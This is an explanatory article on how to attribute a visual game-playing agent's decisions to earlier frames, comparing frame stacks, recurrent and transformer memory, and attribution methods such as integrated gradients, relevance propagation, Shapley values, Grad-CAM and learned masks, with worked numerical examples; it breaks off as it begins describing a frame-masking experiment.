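# Attributing a visual game-playing agent's decisions to earlier frames

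## Why would an agent's decision depend on frames it no longer sees?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to act so as to collect reward. Video games are a common test bed because they supply images, a small set of actions and a score. An agent that plays from pixels receives one image of the screen, called a frame or an observation, at each time step and chooses a joystick position or key press. Attributing a decision to earlier frames means measuring how much those frames contributed to it. For example, a paddle might move up because of where the ball is now, or because of where it was a fifth of a second ago. Most game-playing agents have some access to information from earlier frames because a single image is often not enough to determine what to do next.

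### From pixels to an action

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. When the policy is a neural network, it takes in pixels and outputs one number per action. In many designs these numbers are logits, raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, logits of 2 for "up" and 0 for "down" become probabilities of about 88 and 12 per cent.

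Other agents work from a value estimate, a prediction of future reward. The best-known is the deep Q-network (DQN). In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it on seven games for the Atari 2600 console. A Q value, written Q(s, a), is the reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and plays on from there, with later rewards counting for less. The network shrinks each screen to a grey image of 84 by 84 pixels, passes it through layers of learned filters, and produces Q values for all the legal actions at once. There are between 4 and 18 legal actions, depending on the game. The agent takes the one with the highest Q value, apart from an occasional random move.

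Attribution results depend on which of the agent's outputs is being explained. For example, a frame that shows the agent about to lose a life may lower the Q values of all actions by the same amount. The value estimate then depends heavily on that frame, but the choice of action does not.

### What a single frame leaves out

A game is fully observable if the current frame determines the best action, and partially observable otherwise. The usual example of partial observability is Pong, in which each side moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. A still frame shows where the ball and paddles are, but not where the ball is going. A ball heading for the top corner can look the same as one heading for the bottom corner, so the agent can't tell from that frame which way to move its paddle. A second frame from a moment earlier lets it work out the ball's speed and direction from the change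 in position. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, make the same point about the drifting icebergs in Frostbite.

A fully observable task is called a Markov decision process (MDP), and a partially observable one is called a POMDP. In a POMDP, the agent does not see the environment's state (for an Atari game, the 128 bytes of the console's memory), only an observation that depends on it. A policy that uses only the current observation is in general not optimal. Formally, Mnih and colleagues treated the whole sequence of past screens and actions as the state, which makes the problem an MDP again. But a sequence that grows with every step is an awkward input for a neural network, so in practice designers supply the past in one of three condensed forms.

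### Three ways of supplying the past

The simplest reason is the frame stack. Mnih and colleagues gave DQN the last four frames it had seen, as four layers of one input image. Atari video runs at 60 frames a second, but to save computation the agent uses frame skipping: it looks at and acts on only every fourth emulator frame, repeating its last action in between. One agent step therefore lasts 1/15 of a second. The oldest and newest images in the stack are three steps apart, which is 12 emulator frames or 0.2 seconds. Counting the skipped frames that belong to each image, the stack covers 16 emulator frames, about 0.27 seconds.

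In the original DQN, only four of those 16 emulator frames reached the network. In Space Invaders, the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible to an agent seeing every fourth frame, so Mnih and colleagues had to use every third frame for that game. Later versions take the brighter value of each pixel from the last two emulator frames before each decision. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, explain that Atari games often drew an object only on every other frame and relied on the slow-fading glow of 1970s televisions to fill the gap. With this pooling, eight of the 16 frames contribute to the network's input as four blended pairs, and no method can separate the two frames in a pair from that input alone.

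If an agent sees only a stack of the four most recent frames, the fifth most recent frame has no direct influence on its decision, whatever that frame contained. The frame may still have influenced the decision indirectly, by prompting an earlier action that moved the paddle to where it appears in the current frame. Attribution usually leaves out this indirect influence because it holds the recorded frames fixed and examines only what the network did with them.

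The evidence is mixed on whether four frames are enough for Atari. Hausknecht and Stone could find no game among the 49 in common use that remained partially observable given the last four frames. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, reports that four stacked frames and a skip of four are still the defaults, that changing either has a large effect on DQN's scores, and that Atari is better regarded as a POMDP. His stacking results bear directly on whether four frames are enough, but his skipping results are harder to interpret because a different skip also changes how long the agent must hold each action. The answer is clearer for games built to test memory. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, note that a stack suffices only if the task requires a history of constant length. Their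 version of Breakout with a disappearing ball meets that condition, but their navigation game, in which the agent must build up a map, does not.

The second form is a recurrent state, a vector of fixed size that the network carries from step to step. At each step the network combines the new frame with the old vector to make a new vector, which the policy takes as input. The usual components are the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), whose learned gates control what stays in the vector and what fades. Every frame since the start of the episode can in principle affect the decision, but only through the vector, where it has been mixed with everything that came after. What a frame from 200 steps ago still contributes depends on the training and on the play since then, so one cannot determine it from the architecture alone.

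The third form is the transformer, which keeps a separate representation of each recent frame and computes a weighted combination of them at every step. The frames it can use directly make up its context window. A well-known example is VPT, the Minecraft agent from Baker, Akkaya and colleagues' *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). It learned first by imitating human players on video and then by reinforcement learning. VPT plays at 20 frames a second, so its window of 128 past frames covers 6.4 seconds. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) lists this span among the agent's limitations.

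Frames from before such a window can still affect a decision. If the network processes each segment of frames afresh, it uses nothing from outside the segment. But many agents store the intermediate results of earlier steps, which already drew on frames further back. *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent with 12 layers and a memory of 512 steps, and gives its maximum reach as 12 × 512 = 6144 steps. According to *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), VPT has four transformer blocks that store results for the past 128 steps. By the same calculation, a frame up to 512 steps (25.6 seconds) old might still affect its action. This is only the maximum reach and doesn't show how much influence such old frames have.

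### A recurrent agent against a stack

Hausknecht and Stone compared the first two forms. They built the deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN) by replacing DQN's first fully connected layer with an LSTM of the same size and feeding the network one frame per step instead of a stack. Its image filters process only one frame at a time, so they cannot detect motion, and any information about velocity has to come through the recurrent state.

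They also needed games in which four frames were not enough, so they made games flicker by blanking the screen with probability 0.5 at each step. A stack of four frames then has a 5 in 16 chance of containing fewer than two visible screens, too few to work out where a ball is heading. For flickering Pong, they therefore gave DQN ten frames, which lowers that chance to about 1 per cent, and trained DRQN on runs of ten steps so that both agents learned from the same length of history.

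| Game | DRQN, ordinary | DQN, ordinary | DRQN, flickering | DQN, flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1020 | 1070 | 1032 | 1010 |
| Beam Rider | 3269 | **6923** | 618 | **1686** |
| Bowling | 62 | 72 | 65.5 | 57.3 |
| Centipede | 3534 | 3653 | 4319 | 5268 |
| Chopper Command | 2070 | 1460 | 1330 | 1450 |
| Double Dunk | −2 | −10 | −14 | −16.2 |
| Frostbite | **2875** | 519 | 414 | 436 |
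| Ice Hockey | −4.4 | −3.5 | −5.4 | −4.2 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2048 | 2363 | 1739 | 1824 |
| Pong | not listed | not listed | **12.1** | −9.9 |

Bold type marks the better score where Hausknecht and Stone found the difference statistically significant. On flickering Pong, DRQN beat its opponent by 12 points on average, while DQN lost by 10. Half the screens were blank, so DRQN could hardly have done this without using earlier frames, and individual LSTM units did respond to events such as the ball bouncing off a paddle. But Pong was the exception, as DQN clearly won on Beam Rider in both conditions and most of the other differences were not significant. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence brings no systematic benefit over stacking frames.

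Hausknecht and Stone also tested agents trained on ordinary games by making the screen flicker only during evaluation. Both the recurrent agent, DRQN, and the non-recurrent agent lost much of their score, but DRQN kept a larger share at every level of flicker.

An agent's score is poor evidence of whether it uses old frames. In Frostbite, DRQN scored more than five times as much as the four-frame agent, even though Hausknecht and Stone say that four frames make the ordinary game fully observable, so a longer memory should add little. Wang and colleagues note that a memory module also adds parameters and changes how training proceeds, and either effect can change an agent's score even when it has nothing to remember. In *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2024) also warn against inferring that an agent has memory because its design includes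 recurrence or attention. Finding out what an old frame did requires examining individual decisions.

### Sensitivity, reliance and usefulness

An attribution divides one output of the network, such as the logit of the chosen action, among the parts of its input. A saliency map displays the result as an image, highlighting the pixels or regions that matter most. Most published maps cover the current input. Wang and colleagues also draw them for much earlier frames, by calculating how a tiny change to each old pixel would affect the current Q values through the network's memory.

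An agent's dependence on an earlier frame can mean sensitivity, reliance or usefulness. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when the frame changes very slightly. Reliance is how much the output changes when someone removes the frame or replaces it with a baseline, which is a substitute such as a black, blurred or repeated frame. Usefulness is whether the frame holds information that the best possible policy would need. The three are easy to confuse, but they can differ completely for the same frame.

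Suppose a ball rolls behind a curtain and will come out at an upper or a lower door. The agent must now choose a door, and three earlier frames feed into its choice. Frame A contains a faint speck of visual noise, of brightness a = 0.1. Frame B contains a decorative lamp, fully lit, so b = 1. Frame C contains an arrow that points to the correct door, with c = 1 for up. Suppose further that training has left the agent with this rule for the logit of "up" minus the logit of "down":

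u = 5a + 3 × min(2b, 1) + 0 × c

With the values above u is 3.5, and the agent goes up with a probability of 97 per cent.

| Frame | Sensitivity (change in u per unit of brightness) | Reliance (fall in u with a black frame) | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, noise | 5 | 0.5 | no |
| B, lamp | 0 | 3 | no |
| C, arrow | 0 | 0 | yes |

Sensitivity is highest for the noise. The lamp's sensitivity is zero because its term has already reached its maximum, so dimming the lamp slightly changes nothing. Yet the lamp accounts for most of the decision, because blacking out frame B lowers the probability of going up to 62 per cent. The agent ignores the arrow, the only frame that matters for winning. Reliance also depends on the baseline, the image that replaces the frame. If frame B is replaced with a blurred copy that halves the lamp's brightness, 2b is still 1, u does not change, and the lamp appears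 to play no part.

Sensitivity and reliance are properties of a particular trained agent, whereas usefulness is a property of the game and can sometimes be worked out without an agent. Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, draw related distinctions for whole policies. A policy's context length is how much recent history it takes in. Its memory length is the shortest stretch of recent history on which its actions depend, which may be much shorter. They prove that the shortest memory length among optimal policies is never greater than the furthest distance back on which either the reward or the next observation depends.

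An optimal policy's memory length can be much shorter than that bound. In a task called Repeat First, the reward depends on the very first observation for as many as 831 steps, but Ni and colleagues put the optimal policy's memory length at two, presumably because an agent that answered correctly a step ago can copy its last action. Whether an old frame is useful therefore depends on what other information the agent has.

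## How can a decision be divided among the frames of a stack?

A frame stack is the simplest case for attribution because every frame that can directly affect the decision is part of the network's current input. A stack of four 84-by-84-pixel frames contains 28,224 brightness values, 7,056 per frame. An attribution method gives each value a score, and the scores within a frame are added to give that frame's score. Two methods can divide the same decision very differently even when both are computed correctly, often because they compare the real frames with different substitutes.

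Every method explains a single number, written F below. To explain a choice of action, F can be the score of the chosen action minus the score of the best alternative, so anything that affects all the scores equally cancels out.

### Gradients

The plain gradient measures how sensitive F is to each pixel. A forward pass computes F from the stack, and backpropagation then computes the derivative ∂F/∂xₖᵢ for every pixel i of every frame k. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) explains that changing a pixel whose derivative has a large absolute value would significantly affect the output. The gradient has the same shape as the input, with one map per frame, so the frames stay separate unless a researcher merges them.

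Suppose an agent in a Pong-like game decides between "up" and "down" by this rule:

F = 2(xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the ball's height in the newest frame, in pixels, xₜ₋₁ is its height in the frame before, and F is the logit of "up" minus the logit of "down". A real network would have to work out the heights from the pixels, but the two heights are enough to show the problem. The ball rises from 40 to 43, so F is 6 and the agent moves up. The gradient of F is +2 with respect to the newer height and −2 with respect to the older one. The gradients would be the same if the ball were falling or standing still, so they describe the agent's rule but not how much each height contributed to this decision.

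Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the corresponding input value. The newer frame gets 2 × 43 = 86 and the older one gets −2 × 40 = −80. These scores add up to F, as they always do for a linear rule with no constant term. But their sizes depend on which height counts as zero. If the heights were measured from a line 100 pixels lower, the scores would be 286 and −280, although nothing on the screen would have changed. A pixel value of zero usually means black, so a black object on a bright background gets no credit, however much the agent depends on it.

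Integrated gradients makes the zero point an explicit choice. One picks a baseline stack x′ and computes, for each pixel,

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where gᵢ is the gradient of F for pixel i. In practice one blends the baseline into the real stack in, say, 50 small steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the results and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the real stack and the output for the baseline.

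The lamp in the curtain example shows why the averaging helps. It contributed 3 × min(2b, 1) to the decision, where b is its brightness, and its plain gradient at full brightness was zero. As b rises from 0 to 1, the gradient is 6 until b reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. The average is 3, so the lamp gets 3 points, which is how much F falls when the lamp's frame is blacked out.

### Which frame gets the credit for motion?

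A natural baseline for the moving ball is a ball that stands still. F is zero at this baseline, so integrated gradients divides 6 points between the two frames as follows.

| Height of the static ball | Newer frame | Older frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 43 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 41.5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 0 | 86 | −80 | 6 |

If the baseline is a static ball at 40, the newer frame gets all the credit, because only the newer position differs from the baseline. If the static ball is at 43, the older frame gets all the credit for the same reason. Motion is a property of the pair of frames, and how it is split between them depends on the baseline. A better attribution method would not remove this dependence. The rule is linear, so integrated gradients is exact here, and replacing one frame at a time gives the same numbers.

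The choice of baseline should therefore depend on the question. Filling the whole stack with copies of the older frame gives the baseline at 40, and the attribution then measures what the newest frame added. Filling it with copies of the newest frame gives the baseline at 43, and the attribution then measures what the agent would lose if it had only that frame. The second baseline suits a study of earlier frames better, but it gives them no credit for anything that has not changed, such as a wall of bricks, even if the network detects the wall partly from those frames.

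An all-black baseline is common for integrated gradients, and *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Helmboldt, 2022) describes the method with one. Black frames have a drawback for game-playing agents, however. At the start of an episode there are no earlier frames, so DQN fills the gaps in its stack with zeros. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor, 2016) reports that the network gave wrong value predictions for these opening states, and suggests repeating a real frame instead. Blacking out the three older frames mid-game produces a stack that resembles the start of an episode. F may then change because of that resemblance, and not only because the agent has lost the ball's direction.

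### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and passes it back through the network in portions. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use it as their main method for Atari agents. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among the units i that feed into it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ qᵢ′ⱼ) × Rⱼ

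In the basic rule, qᵢⱼ is the activation of unit i times the weight of its connection to unit j. The portions of relevance that a unit passes down add up to its own relevance, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. In the last step, each unit of the first layer divides its relevance among pixels from all four frames. Relevance propagation therefore also gives a separate map for each frame.

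Researchers have proposed several versions of qᵢⱼ, and the choice matters a great deal for frames. Treat the moving-ball rule as a single unit with weights +2 and −2 and a relevance of 6:

| Rule | Newer frame | Older frame |
|---|---|---|
| Activation × weight | 86 | −80 |
| Positive contributions only | 6 | 0 |
| Squared weights | 3 | 3 |

The rule with positive contributions gives the older frame no relevance because its term in the sum is negative, even though there would be no motion to respond to without that frame. The rule with squared weights gives each frame 4/(4 + 4), or half, of the relevance, regardless of where the ball is.

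For Atari, Beylier and colleagues distribute relevance by positive contributions in the upper layers and by squared weights in the first layer, which mixes the frames. Each first-layer filter therefore divides its relevance among the four frames in fixed proportions set by its weights. Even a completely black frame would receive its usual share from every filter that has relevance to pass on. The frames' content can still change each frame's total by activating different filters, so the totals would reflect both the learned filters and what the frames showed.

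Huber and colleagues developed a selective version that passes relevance on only through the most relevant units. Such a rule could assign all the relevance at a unit that mixes frames to a frame that contributed only slightly more than the others.

### Shapley values over whole frames

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. For a network, the players are parts of the input and the payout is the output. Helmboldt notes that the method can require a great deal of computation because it considers every possible coalition. This would be infeasible for 28,224 separate pixels, but four whole frames have only 2⁴ = 16 combinations of real and replaced frames, and a network can process all 16 stacks in one batch. A stack of ten frames would need 1,024 combinations, and a window of 128 frames would need more than 10³⁸.

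Write v(S) for the value of F when the frames in the set S are real and a baseline replaces the others. The Shapley value of frame k is

φₖ = Σ w(S) × [v(S with k added) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other three frames. The weight w(S) is 1/4 if S contains none or all of the other frames, and 1/12 if it contains one or two of them. This is the same as adding the frames one at a time, in each of the 24 possible orders, and averaging how much F rises when frame k arrives. The four values add up to the difference between F for the full stack and F for the baseline.

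Leave-one-out is an alternative that replaces one frame at a time and records how far F falls. It needs fewer runs, only five for a stack of four. The two methods agree unless the effect of one frame depends on another. In the table below, a and b are each 1 for a real frame and 0 for a replaced one.

| Case | F | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3a + 3b | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 0 |
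| Both needed | 6ab | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | +6 |
| Either suffices | 6 × min(a + b, 1) | 0 and 0 | 3 and 3 | −6 |

When both frames are needed, leave-one-out credits each with the whole decision, so the total is 12, twice the real output. When either frame suffices, it credits neither, because removing one leaves the output unchanged. The Shapley values add up to the real output in every row, but they are the same in every row, so they do not distinguish the cases. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also gives 3 and 3 in every row. The last column, v(both) − v(a alone) − v(b alone) + v(neither), does distinguish the cases, because it measures how far the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects.

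Both kinds of dependence can occur in one stack. Suppose a Pong agent works out the ball's direction from the newest frame and any one of the three older frames. F is 6 if the newest frame and at least one older frame are present, and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out gives the newest frame 6 and each older frame 0, which makes the older frames look irrelevant, but replacing all three together reduces F to 0. The Shapley values are 4.5 for the newest frame and 0.5 for each older one, so the older frames together get a quarter of the credit. Treating them as a single player raises their share to half, because both players are then needed. A claim that earlier frames account for 25 or 50 per cent of a decision therefore means little unless the reader knows how the frames were grouped.

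An interaction score of zero means that the effects of replacing each frame alone sum to the effect of replacing them together, but the agent may still rely on how the frames relate. For the ball that moves from 40 to 43, the score is zero with any static baseline because F is a plain difference, yet the agent responds only to the relation between the two positions.

### From pixel scores to one number per frame

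Gradients, integrated gradients and relevance propagation score individual pixels, so the pixel scores have to be combined into a score for each frame. If Aₖᵢ is the score of pixel i in frame k, the signed total Σᵢ Aₖᵢ measures the frame's net influence towards or away from the action. The absolute total Σᵢ |Aₖᵢ| measures the influence of all its pixels, regardless of direction.

Signed and absolute totals can rank frames differently. Suppose the ball in an older frame contributes +5 to "up" and the opponent's paddle contributes −4, while the newest frame's scores total +2 and none are negative. The newest frame ranks higher by signed total, with 2 against 1, but the older frame ranks higher by absolute total, with 9 against 2. If a method's scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), its signed frame totals do too. However, signed totals make awkward percentages. In the moving-ball example with a baseline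 of zero, the newer frame's 86 points are more than 1,400 per cent of the output.

Absolute totals are vulnerable to noise because a ball covers only a few of a frame's 7,056 pixels. If 7,000 background pixels have scores of either 0.001 or -0.001, they contribute 7 to the absolute total, while four ball pixels with scores of 1 contribute 4. In a custom version of Pong, Beylier and colleagues found that more than 60 per cent of the saliency fell on the background when they used gradients, an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input, or local blurring. Relevance propagation placed a larger share on the game's objects.

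With F fixed as "up" minus "down", a frame that pushes strongly toward "up" in half the decisions and equally strongly toward "down" in the other half has an average signed total of zero, even though it influences every decision. When averaging over many decisions, it therefore helps to sum the signed pixel scores within the frame for each decision, take the absolute value of each sum, and then average those values. Summing within the frame largely cancels pixel noise of mixed sign, and taking absolute values before averaging prevents the frame's opposite effects from cancelling across decisions.

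### Why Grad-CAM cannot separate the frames

Grad-CAM is a popular method for image classifiers that researchers have also applied to Atari agents. It works on the feature maps of a convolutional layer, usually the last one. Each feature map is a small grid that records where on the screen a learned filter responds. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of F with respect to every cell, averages it over each feature map to get that map's weight, and takes the weighted sum of the maps. It then sets negative values to zero and enlarges the result to the size of the screen. In the standard Atari network, the last convolutional layer has 64 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, so the picture is coarse.

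It is also a single picture for the whole stack. Each unit in the first convolutional layer looks at the same small patch of the screen in all four frames and computes

h = max(0, c + sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂ + sₜ₋₃)

where c is a constant and each s is a weighted sum of the patch's pixels in one frame. Only h goes on to the next layer. None of the feature maps higher up belongs to any one frame, just as a sum of 6 does not reveal whether it came from 5 + 1 or 3 + 3. Gradients and relevance propagation get around this because they go back through the first layer to the pixels and use its separate weights for each frame. Grad-CAM stops before it gets there.

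Researchers usually lay a Grad-CAM map over the newest frame, which can mislead. A bright area behind a moving ball may reflect where the ball was three steps earlier, but on the newest frame it covers empty background. A variant called Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the coarse map by a pixel-level gradient map. This produces a different image for each of the four frames, but all the differences come from the gradient map. If a network processed each frame separately before combining them, Grad-CAM could give each frame its own map, because the early feature maps would still belong to individual frames.

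Eigen-CAM, a related method, has the same limitation. *SAFE-RL* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2024) uses it to guide a program that redraws an agent's four input frames so that the agent picks a different action. It computes one saliency map for the stack, copies it to all four frames, and penalises changes outside the highlighted pixels. The penalty therefore covers the same pixels in every frame, although a moving ball occupies different pixels in each. The redrawn frames can differ from one another, but the map cannot show which of the four the agent relied on.

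Samadi and colleagues criticise an earlier method by Huber and colleagues that saved only the current frame and repeated it to fill the stack. A stack of identical frames shows no motion, and they warn that the agent's choices for it may be misleading.

### What studies of Atari agents report

Published studies cover objects in much more detail than frames. Zahavy and colleagues computed the gradient of DQN's value estimate with respect to the whole input stack in Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman, but they displayed it over a single game image and gave no results for individual frames. Their maps showed that the value estimate was sensitive to the digits of the score. In Seaquest, where the player should rescue divers, one map highlighted a diver that the agent was shooting at as if it were an enemy. Even a precise attribution to one frame would not show how the network interpreted that frame.

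Beylier and colleagues go furthest in quantifying saliency maps. They trained agents with four algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman. DQN and its variant QR-DQN reuse past experience stored in a replay buffer, while A2C and PPO learn a policy more directly from recent play. For each agent, they took 50 stacks of four frames and passed relevance from the output back to the network's last hidden layer, where they kept the units that accounted for 90 per cent of it. They then passed the relevance of these units back to the pixels, summed it by object and averaged it over the stacks. They call the result an attention profile, although the networks contain no attention mechanism.

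In Breakout, about 60 per cent of the relevance in the DQN and QR-DQN agents fell on the bricks, compared with about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO. Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their score, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the score display or the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Larger replay buffers raised the share of relevance on the bricks from about 25 to about 60 per cent, and DQN agents trained with smaller buffers coped better with the new colour.

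This is good evidence that the profiles track something the agents rely on, but it does not show which frames they rely on. The new colour appears in every frame of the stack, so the test changes all four at once. Bricks also look almost the same from one frame to the next, so the frames probably carry redundant information about them, and replacing any one frame might change little.

The paper's other experiments also don't show whether the agents relied more on the ball's current position or on its earlier ones. In the custom Pong, some agents played with a second ball that brought no reward. That ball still received some relevance, and the agents still went after it in controlled trials. When Beylier and colleagues made the ball faster but not the paddles, relevance shifted towards the agent's own paddle. They also repeated their main Atari and Pong comparisons with three other saliency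 methods and found broadly the same patterns. But according to its formula, one of these methods blurs small patches of only the newest frame, so it cannot detect reliance on older frames.

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues had already tracked the relevance of objects in Breakout while a DQN agent trained. According to Beylier and colleagues, that study linked the emergence of strategies to network depth and replay memory size. Its object totals also don't measure how much each frame contributed.

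| Study | Method | Treatment of the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Zahavy and colleagues | Gradient of the value estimate | Displayed over one game image |
| Samadi and colleagues | Eigen-CAM | Merged into one map; overview figure shows only the newest frame |
| Beylier and colleagues | Relevance propagation and three others | Added up by object; method figure shows one of the four frames |

Profiling relevance by frame would require little change to existing methods. The formula that Beylier and colleagues use adds up relevance over any chosen set of inputs, which could be a whole frame or the ball in one frame. For a simulated human arm, they already compare the relevance of vision with that of the body's position and movement signals. The arm's joint velocities are separate inputs, and their share of the relevance rose during training while that of the accelerations fell. In a stack of Atari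 frames, velocity exists only as a difference between frames, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that adding up relevance by object may obscure it.

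## What happens when chosen frames are masked?

A direct way to test whether an agent relies on an older frame is to hide that frame and let the agent keep playing. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Atari agents that had a stack of four frames and a recurrent memory. They also trained a separate network to estimate how much of the stack they could hide without changing the agent's behaviour. From these experiments, and from retraining agents with shorter stacks, they concluded that older frames matter less than newer ones but that even a recurrent agent generally needs a stack.

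### From Granger causality to an agent's actions

The study builds on Granger causality, an idea from time-series statistics. One series Granger-causes another if its past values improve forecasts of the other, even when the forecasts already use all other available information. For example, rainfall in the hills Granger-causes the river level in a town if forecasts of the level get worse without the rainfall data.

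Shi and colleagues treat the agent as the forecaster and the best possible action as the thing to forecast. A set of features in the stack then causes the agent's actions if the agent chooses better actions with those features than without them. The agent's error at one step is

e = L(a\*, a) + α × |v\* − v|

where a and v are the agent's action and value estimate, a\* and v\* are the best possible action and its true value, and α is a small weight. L is a distance between actions. In Atari the agent outputs a probability for each action, so Shi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one set of probabilities into the other. The contribution of a set of features S over a recorded run is

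C(S) = Σ γᵗ × [eₜ(without S) − eₜ(with everything)]

where γ is a discount just below 1. If C(S) is positive, S contains at least one cause.

Nobody knows the best action at every moment of an Atari game, so this formula is unusable as it stands. Shi and colleagues get around the problem with the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The distance from the best action to the action with some features hidden is at most the distance from the best action to the agent's normal action, plus the distance between the agent's two actions. Subtracting the normal error from both sides removes a\*, and the same step removes v\*:

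C(hidden) ≤ Σ γᵗ × [L(a_masked, a_normal) + α × |v_masked − v_normal|]

Anyone with a copy of the agent can calculate the right-hand side by running the network with and without the mask. This value cannot be negative, and if it is zero, hiding the features did not make the agent's choices any worse.

The bound also changes what the method measures, from whether a feature helps the agent play well to whether the agent relies on it. In the curtain example, a decorative lamp raised the probability of "up" from 62 to 97 per cent. Blacking out the lamp increases the distance from the best action by 0.35 if the upper door is correct, and reduces it by 0.35 if the lower door is correct. Over equal numbers of both cases, the lamp's contribution averages zero, so by the original definition it causes nothing. But the bound is 0.35 in every case, because blacking out the lamp always changes the agent's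 behaviour. The bound is the better measure for attribution, although it no longer quite matches Granger's idea of causality.

Shi and colleagues also depart from ordinary Granger analysis, which fits one forecasting model with a given series and another without it. They keep the agent's network unchanged, so it has to process masked images unlike those it saw in training.

### Training a network to hide pixels

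The mask network takes in a stack and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel of every frame. Multiplying the stack by these numbers leaves pixels with a 1 unchanged and turns pixels with a 0 black. Training minimises

loss = bound − β × (total amount hidden)

The bound penalises any change in the agent's actions or value estimates, and the other term rewards hiding pixels. The sparsity weight β sets their relative importance.

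Shi and colleagues trained their agents with PPO and recorded 10,000 episodes of 64 steps each, or 640,000 stacks. The mask network is a U-Net, in which an encoder condenses an image and a decoder produces an output at full resolution. The encoder is a frozen copy of the agent's image filters, so they trained only the decoder. The trained network produces the masks for a new stack in a single pass.

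Each frame gets its own mask, which Grad-CAM could not provide. In a driving game, the masks highlighted other cars, most strongly in the two newest frames. Shi and colleagues read this as evidence that a car seen earlier matters less to the current decision. They caution that the masks show only relative importance, and that the two oldest frames may still matter.

The number of frames that appear to matter depends on β. Suppose that hiding a car in the newest frame would change the agent's behaviour by 0.4, and that hiding it in the older frames would change it by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. For the same agent, the mask keeps the car in three frames if the reward for hiding a car is 0.08, in two if it is 0.15, and in only the newest if it is 0.3. A claim that a decision draws on two frames should therefore include the value of β, and preferably results for several values.

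Like gradient times input, the masks tend to miss black objects, since hiding a black pixel changes nothing. The discount can also mislead because it depends on a step's position in the recording, not on the lag between a frame and a decision. With γ = 0.99, an error at the last of the 64 steps counts 53 per cent as much as one at the first, however old the frames that influenced the decision are.

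To check whether training on whole episodes helped, Shi and colleagues trained the same network in two other ways, both using separate moments of play. One used a version of Granger causality without time, and the other imitated the agent's actions. Averaged over seven episodes, the agent scored at least as well with each of the three kinds of mask as with the full images. Training on whole episodes matched the agent's actions and values more closely than the other two methods did. It also did best on another measure, but this is less impressive because that measure is almost the same as its training objective.

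### Do the highlighted pixels contain what an agent needs?

Shi and colleagues also compared their masks with three existing saliency methods. Two of these disturb parts of the image and record the effect. They are SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) and the Gaussian method of Greydanus and colleagues, who also studied recurrent agents. The third method uses gradients. For each method, Shi and colleagues trained policies that received only the pixels it selected, and averaged the scores over five training runs.

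| Method that selected the pixels | Enduro | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| Mask network | 2903 | 2517 |
| SARFA | 2369 | 2085 |
| Gaussian perturbation | 1741 | 1830 |
| Gradient | 819 | 836 |

The mask network did best in both games, beating SARFA by about a fifth. But the scores came from new policies trained on the selected pixels, so they measure how useful those pixels were for learning the game, not whether the original agent relied on them. The masks may also transfer some of the original agent's skill, because they come from its trained filters and can point a new policy to the important objects.

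The table has no score for a policy that saw everything, so it does not show how much the masks lowered the scores. Published results cannot supply that baseline. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, gives a score of 758.3 for Enduro after 40 million game frames, lower than even the policies with gradient-selected pixels achieved. The difference probably reflects how long or how well the agents trained. The comparison between methods would also be fairer if every method had to keep the same number of pixels.

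*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains masks for agents in the Atari games Gopher and Ms. Pacman and relates them to separate components of the reward. In one Gopher scene, the agent prefers moving left to moving left and firing, which the paper explains by the larger Q value for moving left under the component for hitting gophers. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measures how strongly states affect actions and how that importance changes over time. Neither paper confirms or refutes the ranking of frames that Shi and colleagues proposed earlier.

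### Hiding frames while the agent plays

In the masking experiment, Shi and colleagues numbered the frames in the stack from 1, the oldest, to 4, the newest. They blacked out parts of the chosen frames at every step while a trained agent played, and compared its average scores. The scheme "34", for example, hides parts of the two newest frames. Here, "hiding a frame" means hiding only part of it.

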